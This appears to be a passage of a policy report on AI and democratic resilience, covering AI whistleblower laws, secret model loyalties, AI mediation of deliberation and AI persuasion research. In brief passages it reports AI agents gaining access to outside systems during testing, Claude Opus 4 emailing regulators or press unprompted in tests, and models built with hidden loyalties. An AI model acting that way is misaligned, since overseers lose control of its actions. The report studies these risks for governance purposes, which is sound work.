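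Staffing figures could provide an earlier warning. If AI replaces the people who carry out repression, places that adopt it should need fewer police officers and officials to make the same number of arrests or prevent the same amount of unrest. If AI only makes those people more effective, staffing should hold steady or rise. Researchers could test this by adding police numbers to a design like Xu's. A fall in protests alone would not show which is happening, because protests can become rarer even if the government relies on its police as much as before.

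Researchers could also test how much rulers depend on officials by measuring how much of a heavily automated agency's work continues, and for how long, when its officials strike. They would need to separate routine tasks, such as issuing payments, from those that require someone to use force or take legal responsibility.

A democracy could also run the test on itself. An agency could hold an exercise in which a leader gives an unlawful order, all staff refuse, and independent observers record how much of the order the AI systems can carry out without them.

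## Whether whistleblower protection can expose misuse of AI

A leader who can govern with very few people still needs those few to keep quiet, which is why CORDA lists whistleblower protection next to preventing AI-enabled coups. Outsiders would see little sign of a secret loyalty or a private arrangement for access to a powerful model. Most of the evidence would be inside a company or government agency, where staff have usually signed confidentiality agreements. Protecting staff who speak up could help even if nobody reports anything, because a plotter who expects colleagues to talk has to keep the group small or give up the plan.

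### From seeing a problem to stopping it

A disclosure stops misuse only if an insider sees the misuse, recognises it, reports it and convinces someone who has the power to act. Whistleblower law mostly affects the decision to report.

What employees see depends on how their employer divides the work. Someone who trains one part of a model may never learn who uses the finished system, and whistleblower laws don't give staff a right to find out. Even those who see evidence of misuse may not recognise it, since a chief executive could explain unusual access as security testing. Employers in California must tell staff about their right to report, but knowing about that right doesn't help staff recognise a secret loyalty.

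The law can do much more to help an insider report misuse of AI than to ensure that officials believe the report. It can ban retaliation, cancel agreements that forbid reporting, and provide a confidential channel. Whether officials believe the report depends on the documents the insider can provide and on whether anyone in the office understands them. Anonymous reports are harder to assess because officials may be unable to ask the insider questions.

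Finally, whoever receives the report has to be independent of the person accused. A report about a president may achieve nothing if it goes to an attorney general he appointed.

### The law in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is the main US law written for AI whistleblowers. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it bars them from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most of a company's engineers probably don't qualify. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments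 narrowed eligibility.

What these employees may report is also narrow. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

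- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Using an obedient model to seize power might not fit this definition, because the model would be under human control. SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

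California's law requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to let covered employees report anonymously within the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must update the employee monthly and send summaries to its officers and directors quarterly. The summaries do not go to any officer or director whom the report accuses. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises the law overall but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring employers to post employees' rights.

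The European Union's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among those who may use it. The channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, has a secure inbox through which officials can ask anonymous whistleblowers follow-up questions, so anonymity is less of an obstacle to an investigation. People with no professional connection to a provider can use a separate complaints channel, but the Commission requires them to identify themselves.

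At first, the channel offered confidentiality without legal protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the Whistleblower Directive would cover reports about the AI Act only from August 2, 2026. The 2019 directive bans retaliation and makes the employer prove that a dismissal was unrelated to the report. It also protects people who go public if official channels fail or the danger is imminent.

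The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with senators from both parties, would cover many more people than SB 53. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

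| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection since August 2, 2026 | Bill |
| Who | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, shareholders, managers and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI |
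| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Employer, national authorities, AI Office; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people in the company |
| Remedy | Lawsuit, with attorney's fees | Set by national law; employer has the burden of proof | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages |

Under the federal bill, an employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court if no final decision came within 180 days. No contract, including an agreement to settle disputes by private arbitration, could waive these rights.

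Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps. An employee who reports a danger may also have to show that the company failed to "appropriately respond", a phrase the bill doesn't define, so an employer could claim that even a token response was enough. The bill wouldn't protect people at outside organisations that test a developer's models, and it doesn't cover breaches of state AI laws. It also doesn't mention visas or unvested shares, either of which could give an employee a strong reason to stay silent.

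States continue to act in the meantime. Tam's *United States* describes a Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. New York's general whistleblower law already protects employees, former employees and contractors in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Many AI workers there therefore have broader protection than SB 53 offers in California.

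A Utah bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

### An engineer with a lawful but alarming discovery

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the system that controls who can use a large AI company's models. She finds that the chief executive and two aides have been using an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, and that nobody logs what they do with it. They seem to be working on political strategy. As far as she knows, none of this is illegal.

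SB 53 probably doesn't help her directly. Managing access may not make her a covered employee, and a model that gives political advice doesn't create a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Her best hope is the safety framework that a large developer must publish and follow, which has to cover the risks of using its models internally. If her company committed in its framework to logging all internal use, the executive's exemption would violate SB 53. She could then also rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the government. But companies write their own frameworks, and hers may not have made that commitment.

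An employee in California could send an anonymous report to the EU's AI Office if her company provides models in the EU. She would need to point to a breach of the AI Act, perhaps a failure to manage a serious risk. The EU's whistleblower directive would probably not protect her job.

The federal bill would cover her as an employee and let her report to a member of Congress. She would have to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A lawyer could argue that secret access to such a model threatens national security, but the danger is hard to call specific when nobody is known to have a plan to misuse the model.

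US law already has a category that would suit her better. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, most federal civil servants can report an "abuse of authority", even if no law has been broken. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill has an equivalent for private companies. Adding one would be difficult because executives legitimately have powers that other staff lack, but a legislature could limit the category to hidden or unlogged access to the most capable models.

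### What AI company employees have made public

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The law gave him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

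That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. SB 53 requires only some of these measures.

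A case in 2025 was more closely related to concentrated power. That April, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a court to let them file a brief against the company's plan to restructure because they feared it would end the nonprofit parent's control of the company. OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control. The former employees may have influenced that decision, but so may the attorneys general of California and Delaware, with whom OpenAI had been negotiating.

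Other cases are harder to interpret. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and colleagues may become more cautious either way.

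In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that these warnings drew a broader reaction than earlier ones, with Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz joining calls for legislation. Lawmakers were probably more receptive because several AI agents had recently gained access to outside systems during testing.

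Nearly all of these people were warning about risks or company policy, and none exposed a hidden attempt to use AI to gain power. Their experience is useful evidence of how companies treat critics and how politicians react, but it provides little evidence of whether an insider would reveal such an attempt.

### How often employees expose wrongdoing

Research on corporate fraud offers a rough comparison. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties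 significantly changed as a result.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, and the False Claims Act lets a person who reveals fraud against the government keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15 to 30 percent. The industries differ in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

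Legal 500 notes that the federal AI bill offers whistleblowers no reward. However, a company might be defrauding the government if it sold the military an AI system with a secret loyalty while claiming that the system met its contract. An employee who revealed this could qualify for a reward under the existing law, and the reward could be very large because defence contracts are so large.

The fraud data include only cases that somebody discovered. In a later study, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same economists estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected. They used the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to hire new auditors who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. They compared how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others.

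Employees might be more or less likely to expose an AI-enabled power grab than accounting fraud. Many people who would tolerate accounting fraud would object to a coup. But accounting fraud is clearly illegal and often leaves records for years, whereas an insider at an AI company might have only weeks to act on ambiguous evidence.

### Secrecy, trade secrets and false alarms

Many of the most dangerous uses of AI would be in military or intelligence work, where ordinary whistleblower protection is weakest. The federal bill covers only "lawful" disclosures, so it wouldn't protect someone who gave classified information to a journalist. The EU directive leaves the rules on classified information to other laws.

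The United States has official channels for reporting secret abuses. In 2019, an intelligence officer used one to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence kept it from Congress for weeks. It came out under political pressure, and the House impeached Trump, but the Senate acquitted him. The channel exposed the president's conduct, although an official who served under him was able to delay the complaint.

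Edward Snowden went outside the official channels in 2013, when he revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. His disclosure led to a change in the law. An appeals court found the programme unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it in that form, but Snowden still faces charges under the Espionage Act and lives in Russia.

Trade secret law is less of an obstacle to whistleblowers than companies' confidentiality agreements suggest. Since 2016, US law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of the law. But an engineer who reported a lawful misuse of AI could not safely rely on this rule, because it covers only suspected violations.

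Companies can reasonably object that insiders will sometimes be wrong. An employee who sees only part of a project may mistake an authorised security test for a plot, and a public accusation could harm innocent people or reveal how to get around a safeguard. Both SB 53 and the federal bill protect employees who are honestly mistaken if they had reasonable grounds. They limit the harm by directing reports to officials or managers, who can investigate before anyone goes public. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure if these channels fail or the danger is serious and imminent. That exception would matter most when the officials who receive the reports are involved in the misuse.

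### Fewer people left to notice

Whistleblowing depends on human witnesses, and AI could leave companies with fewer of them. If *n* people see the misuse and each independently reports it with probability *q*, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table uses invented values of *q*.

| People who see the misuse | Each has a 5% chance of reporting | Each has a 15% chance of reporting |
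|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | over 99% |
| 20 | 64% | 96% |
| 5 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 5% | 15% |

Suppose that under weak legal protection each witness has a 5 percent chance of talking, independently of the others. With 100 witnesses, someone will almost certainly talk. With five, tripling each person's chance to 15 percent still leaves a 44 percent chance that nobody does. The real chance that someone talks is probably lower than this calculation gives, because a plotter would choose loyal colleagues and people often stay silent when everyone around them does.

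AI companies say that AI already does much of their work. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and its own models made the ratings behind the second. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities.

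None of these figures measures how many people could notice misuse. An engineer who reviews code that Claude wrote may still spot something suspicious, although she may understand it less well than code she wrote herself. A better measure would be how many people can see each model's training data, access records and final tests, but companies don't routinely publish that number.

Outsiders could replace some of the missing witnesses. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Because the government would pay them instead of the company, these evaluators would be better placed to expose misuse by a chief executive than by a president.

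AI systems might also report misuse themselves. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or the press about apparent wrongdoing when testers had given it access to email and told it to act boldly. A system that did this in ordinary use could raise many false alarms, since it might see only part of the situation or be misled by forged evidence. Anyone able to give a model a secret loyalty could probably also train it not to report them.

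## Whether AI helps citizens deliberate or helps others steer them

Exposing a misuse of AI achieves little if the public is too divided to respond. Some researchers therefore treat better public discussion as a defence of democracy in its own right, and think AI could bring it to far more people than human organisers can. But an AI system that can write a statement five people will agree on can probably also persuade them. Studies of AI persuasion have involved many more people than studies of AI mediation.

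Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that deliberation can make democracy more resilient by reducing partisans' fear of each other. Partisans overestimate how extreme their opponents are. If they also expect those opponents to abuse democratic rules, they have a reason to break the rules first, even if they value democracy. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which correcting such beliefs increased support for democratic norms. A leader who relies on partisan fear would then find it harder to win support for attacking the courts or the press.

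Deliberation could also give citizens a say over AI itself, which is the main reason the AI & Democracy Foundation promotes citizens' assemblies.

### How a citizens' assembly works

To form an assembly, organisers typically invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw the members from those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and so on. Most assemblies have 50 to 200 members. Over several weekends, the members question experts, campaigners and people affected by the issue. They meet at small tables to discuss what they have heard, and trained facilitators try to stop anyone from dominating. Finally, they vote on recommendations, and the government or parliament that set up the assembly decides what to do with them.

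Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends discussing abortion and in 2017 recommended legalising it. Parliament called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66 percent voted to remove the constitutional ban.

A deliberative poll is similar, but the participants don't write joint recommendations. They answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion, and the organisers publish how their answers changed.

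Very few people take part in either. Even if the UK, with about 54 million adults, held 100 assemblies of 100 people every year, each adult would have roughly a 1 percent chance of serving at some point in 60 years.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI system that does part of a facilitator's job. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It resembles a mediator who speaks to each side privately and then proposes a text that everyone might accept. A group of about five people spends 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

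1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. The participants rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
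6. The system drafts revised statements in the same way. The participants rank them and then choose between the old winner and the new one.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as an example of the counting rule. It compares the drafts in pairs, and a draft that beats every other one wins. This doesn't guarantee a compromise. Suppose three people prefer draft A to B and B to C, while the other two prefer C to B and B to A. Everyone might find B acceptable, but A wins because three of the five prefer it to each alternative. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues for a voting rule that would guarantee minorities some influence in every possible deliberation.

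In practice, the minority did fairly well. They made up 29 percent of their group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements. That weight rose to 36 percent after the criticisms, probably because the minority had more to criticise.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes them all as a representative sample, but most were volunteers from an online research platform. Only the 200 people in a "virtual citizens' assembly" were chosen to match the population.

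Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. In each group, one randomly chosen member wrote the group statement after some training, with a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better.

The effect on division is more important for democratic resilience. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. People who only read and rated one another's opinions didn't move closer together, so the mediation seems to have mattered. But groups also converged when they had preferred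 the human mediator's statement, so a person might have achieved the same thing more slowly.

The virtual assembly met for three weekly one-hour sessions and didn't hear from experts. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts. But they surveyed people immediately before and after the sessions, so they couldn't tell whether the new agreement lasted.

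### Later tests and criticism

The closest later experiment, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), also came from Google DeepMind but had less encouraging results. In it, 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide $7,200 of real money among charities. An AI facilitator joined their five-minute text chats in some rounds. The facilitator didn't significantly increase agreement, though participants preferred having it.

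Participants said they liked AI facilitation mainly because it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal than before. The facilitators also shifted the share of money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process under the conditions where this happened. People may therefore be poor judges of whether an AI facilitator is steering them.

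Parisi and colleagues used ordinary chatbots in a live discussion, whereas Tessler and colleagues trained their models specifically to write statements that groups would endorse, so the experiment wasn't a replication of the Habermas Machine. Participants also knew that groups with more agreement would have more influence over the donations, which gave them a reason to agree even without a facilitator. The steering result came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming. Still, the experiment shows that one shouldn't assume the Habermas Machine's results apply to any chatbot a town council might add to a meeting.

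Other critics question the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, so a system that optimises for consensus may work against deliberation. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that people have a secondary role in the machine's process. Participants write to the system and judge what it produces, but they never speak to each other. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) object more broadly to treating a weakness of democracy as a problem for technology to solve.

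Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. They accept that private mediation loses some benefits of meeting in person, such as the chance to form relationships. They also say the system can't check facts and should be only one part of a larger process. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) similarly notes that the system does nothing to inform participants. The system therefore replaces the facilitator, but not the weekends participants spend hearing evidence before they deliberate.

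### Whether deliberation reduces polarisation

The best-known test is "America in One Room", a deliberative poll held in Texas in September 2019. More than 500 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same questions without deliberating. James Fishkin and his colleagues at Stanford found that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and felt less hostile toward each other. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave before they could apply to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 percent.

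*DeliberationBench* (2026) confirms that the deliberative polls it examined reduced partisan polarisation. It found no evidence that talking to a chatbot about the same issues did so, although the conversations changed people's opinions. The difference may be due to time, since the chatbot conversations lasted ten minutes on average and the polls lasted a whole weekend. But it may also mean that meeting political opponents reduces polarisation more than learning about the issue does.

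There is less evidence that the effect lasts. Enríquez and colleagues write that deliberation reduces hostility between parties "with persistent effects" and cite a 2024 paper by Fishkin's team. The team followed the participants for about a year and found that their voting intentions and behaviour differed from the control group's, a difference it attributes to greater political engagement. More engaged citizens are valuable to a democracy, but they may not still feel warmer toward the other party.

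Tessler and colleagues describe research on citizens' assemblies as mixed, with some assemblies bringing opinions closer together and others driving them apart.

It is also unclear how far the benefits reach people who didn't take part. Enríquez and colleagues say the benefits sometimes spread through participants' social networks, but the study they cite concerns an anti-bullying programme in 56 American schools. More relevant evidence comes from Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of about two dozen voters studies a ballot measure and writes a page of findings that the state sends to every voter. In 2010, 21 of 24 panellists opposed a measure for longer prison sentences. In a survey experiment, voters who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure, but many voters never read the findings, and the measure passed.

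### Public input into AI systems

Several developers have asked the public how their AI should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own rules by about half. Anthropic trained a research model on this list. It later drew on the exercise to add a principle about disability rights to the rules for Claude 3, one of its commercial models.

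OpenAI awarded ten grants of $100,000 in 2023 for experiments with democratic input. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should answer difficult questions, compared their views with its model specification, and changed some passages where the two differed. Meta has held deliberative polls with Stanford on bullying in virtual reality and on chatbots, without promising to follow the results.

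The public therefore had some influence, but companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. They asked how a chatbot should behave. They did not ask the questions that matter most for preventing concentration of power, such as who should control the most capable systems and how quickly companies should develop them.

### How well AI persuades people

The largest persuasion experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), took place between December 2024 and May 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed a political issue by text with one of 19 language models, which argued for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position out of 100 before and after the conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive standard model, raised agreement by nearly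 12 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

Tailoring AI's arguments to each person, which many people fear, increased persuasion by less than one point. Providing facts worked better: models told to rely on information were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Training also mattered more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose the most convincing of at least 12 possible replies. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not prevent other groups from building persuasive ones.

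Of the models' claims, 81 percent passed the fact-check, but the more persuasive models and methods tended to be less accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. False claims may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people change their minds.

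In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers offered the best persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the ten policy issues. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
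|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. AI's advantage thus seems to come from the amount of information it provides, and it might lose that advantage in a spoken conversation.

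Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The proportion of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

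Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of it remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, participants answered the same questions again five to ten months later, and AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### From an experiment to an election

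People's opinions on a policy are easier to change than their votes. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points in Canada and Poland. But such studies pay participants to talk to the chatbot, and a campaign would have to persuade voters to do so without pay.

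Reach and timing can matter more than how persuasive a conversation is. The average effect on the electorate is roughly:

share of voters who have the conversation × points it moves them × share of the effect left on election day

The table uses the 2026 results for the campaign's chatbot. The other figures are invented.

| Use of AI | Share of voters | Points moved | Effect left | Average effect |
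|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot, ten months before the election | 2% | 12.9 | 15% | 0.04 points |
| Campaign chatbot, in the last few days | 2% | 12.9 | 100% | 0.26 points |
| Popular assistant with a slight political slant | 40% | 2 | 100% | 0.8 points |

The popular assistant has the largest overall effect because people already use it for other purposes, even though each conversation is much less persuasive. Rival campaigns' chatbots could partly cancel each other out, but campaigns couldn't easily counter an assistant that voters don't think of as political. These are changes in opinion rather than votes, but even a small change could decide a close election.

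### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI widely in the US elections of November 2026. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 220 advertisements with AI-generated content. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* reports that campaigns and other groups had spent more than $137 million to air them. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) puts the comparable figure for 2024 at $50,000. Both amounts cover airtime, not the cost of the AI, and the project thinks the 2026 figure is almost certainly too low.

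Some of these advertisements use fabricated footage of opponents speaking. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a realistic video that appeared to show James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, reading his old social media posts aloud. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that the video's "AI generated" label was easy to miss and that no federal rule limited the use of AI in political messages.

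Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to a company whose AI exchanges personalised text messages with voters. Such conversations are closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Campaigns also tried to influence what general-purpose chatbots said about them, for instance by designing websites for AI systems to read. A cybersecurity firm found dozens of apparently AI-generated sites that posed as local newspapers to get favourable coverage into chatbots' answers.

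Chatbots could mislead voters even if no one intends them to. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that leading chatbots gave wrong, incomplete or outdated answers to more than a quarter of basic questions about the midterms. In a survey by political consultants, at least 38 percent of voters had received election information from an AI search summary, but only 1 percent considered AI their most credible source.

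All of this describes how campaigns and voters used AI, but it doesn't show whether AI changed anyone's vote. Finding that out would require an experiment, such as one in which a campaign uses AI to text a random half of its list and then compares turnout and support between the two halves. Using AI in television advertisements is unlikely to have a large effect, since political advertising generally has little effect.

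### What would decide which effect dominates

Persuasion is easier to scale than deliberation. AI can easily summarise thousands of opinions, but, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. They must also want to take part, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A persuasive assistant doesn't need to recruit anyone, because people come to it for help with other things. Unless governments pay people to take part in deliberation, as many citizens' assemblies do, AI will probably expose far more citizens to persuasion than to deliberation.

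Who controls the system matters for both uses. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its developers could still decide which positions it would argue for. A mediator's operator has similar power over which questions the group discusses and how the system counts participants' rankings. Labeling messages as AI-generated is a weak safeguard, since research so far has not found that it makes them less persuasive. It would help more if outsiders could inspect a mediator's instructions and rejected drafts, or run a second mediator on the same opinions and compare the results. Participants should also keep the final vote, as they do with the Habermas Machine.

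Deliberation also has to affect decisions. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but then rejected some and weakened others. Ireland's abortion assembly had more effect because a binding referendum followed. Enríquez and colleagues want to keep AI away from formal decisions and use it to support the informal discussion around them. This limits the damage a biased mediator could do, but governments and AI companies can easily ignore a discussion that doesn't bind them. If the results were binding, they would have much more reason to try to control the mediator.

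## How it fits and conflicts with existing AI governance

People can abuse an AI system even if it works as its developer intended. Most work on AI governance is about whether a system is dangerous and whether its developer is careful. Democratic resilience adds the questions of who commands the system and who could stop them. For example, a model that refuses to help terrorists and never deceives its developer would pass most safety tests, but it would still be dangerous if it followed the chief executive's orders even when they were illegal.

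### What existing programmes cover

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on January 25, 2026, gives a good idea of what a major AI safety funder counts as part of the field. It lists six subject areas:

- technical work, such as evaluating models and securing their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- government policy
- policies for the leading AI companies, such as incident reporting and outside audits
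- international agreements
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis, including research on how a catastrophe might happen

None of the six areas is about concentrated power. The call's two examples of catastrophe are malicious people misusing AI and humanity losing control of it. But a malicious person could be a president or a chief executive, so research on coups would fit into several of the areas. Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden did most of the research for the report on AI-enabled coups while working at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. The call excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks, so a project to defend courts against ordinary democratic backsliding would probably not have qualified.

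The British government uses the word "resilience" differently. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) justifies the grant programme on the grounds that AI's risks depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model itself. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, received over 300 applications and chose 20 projects for grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

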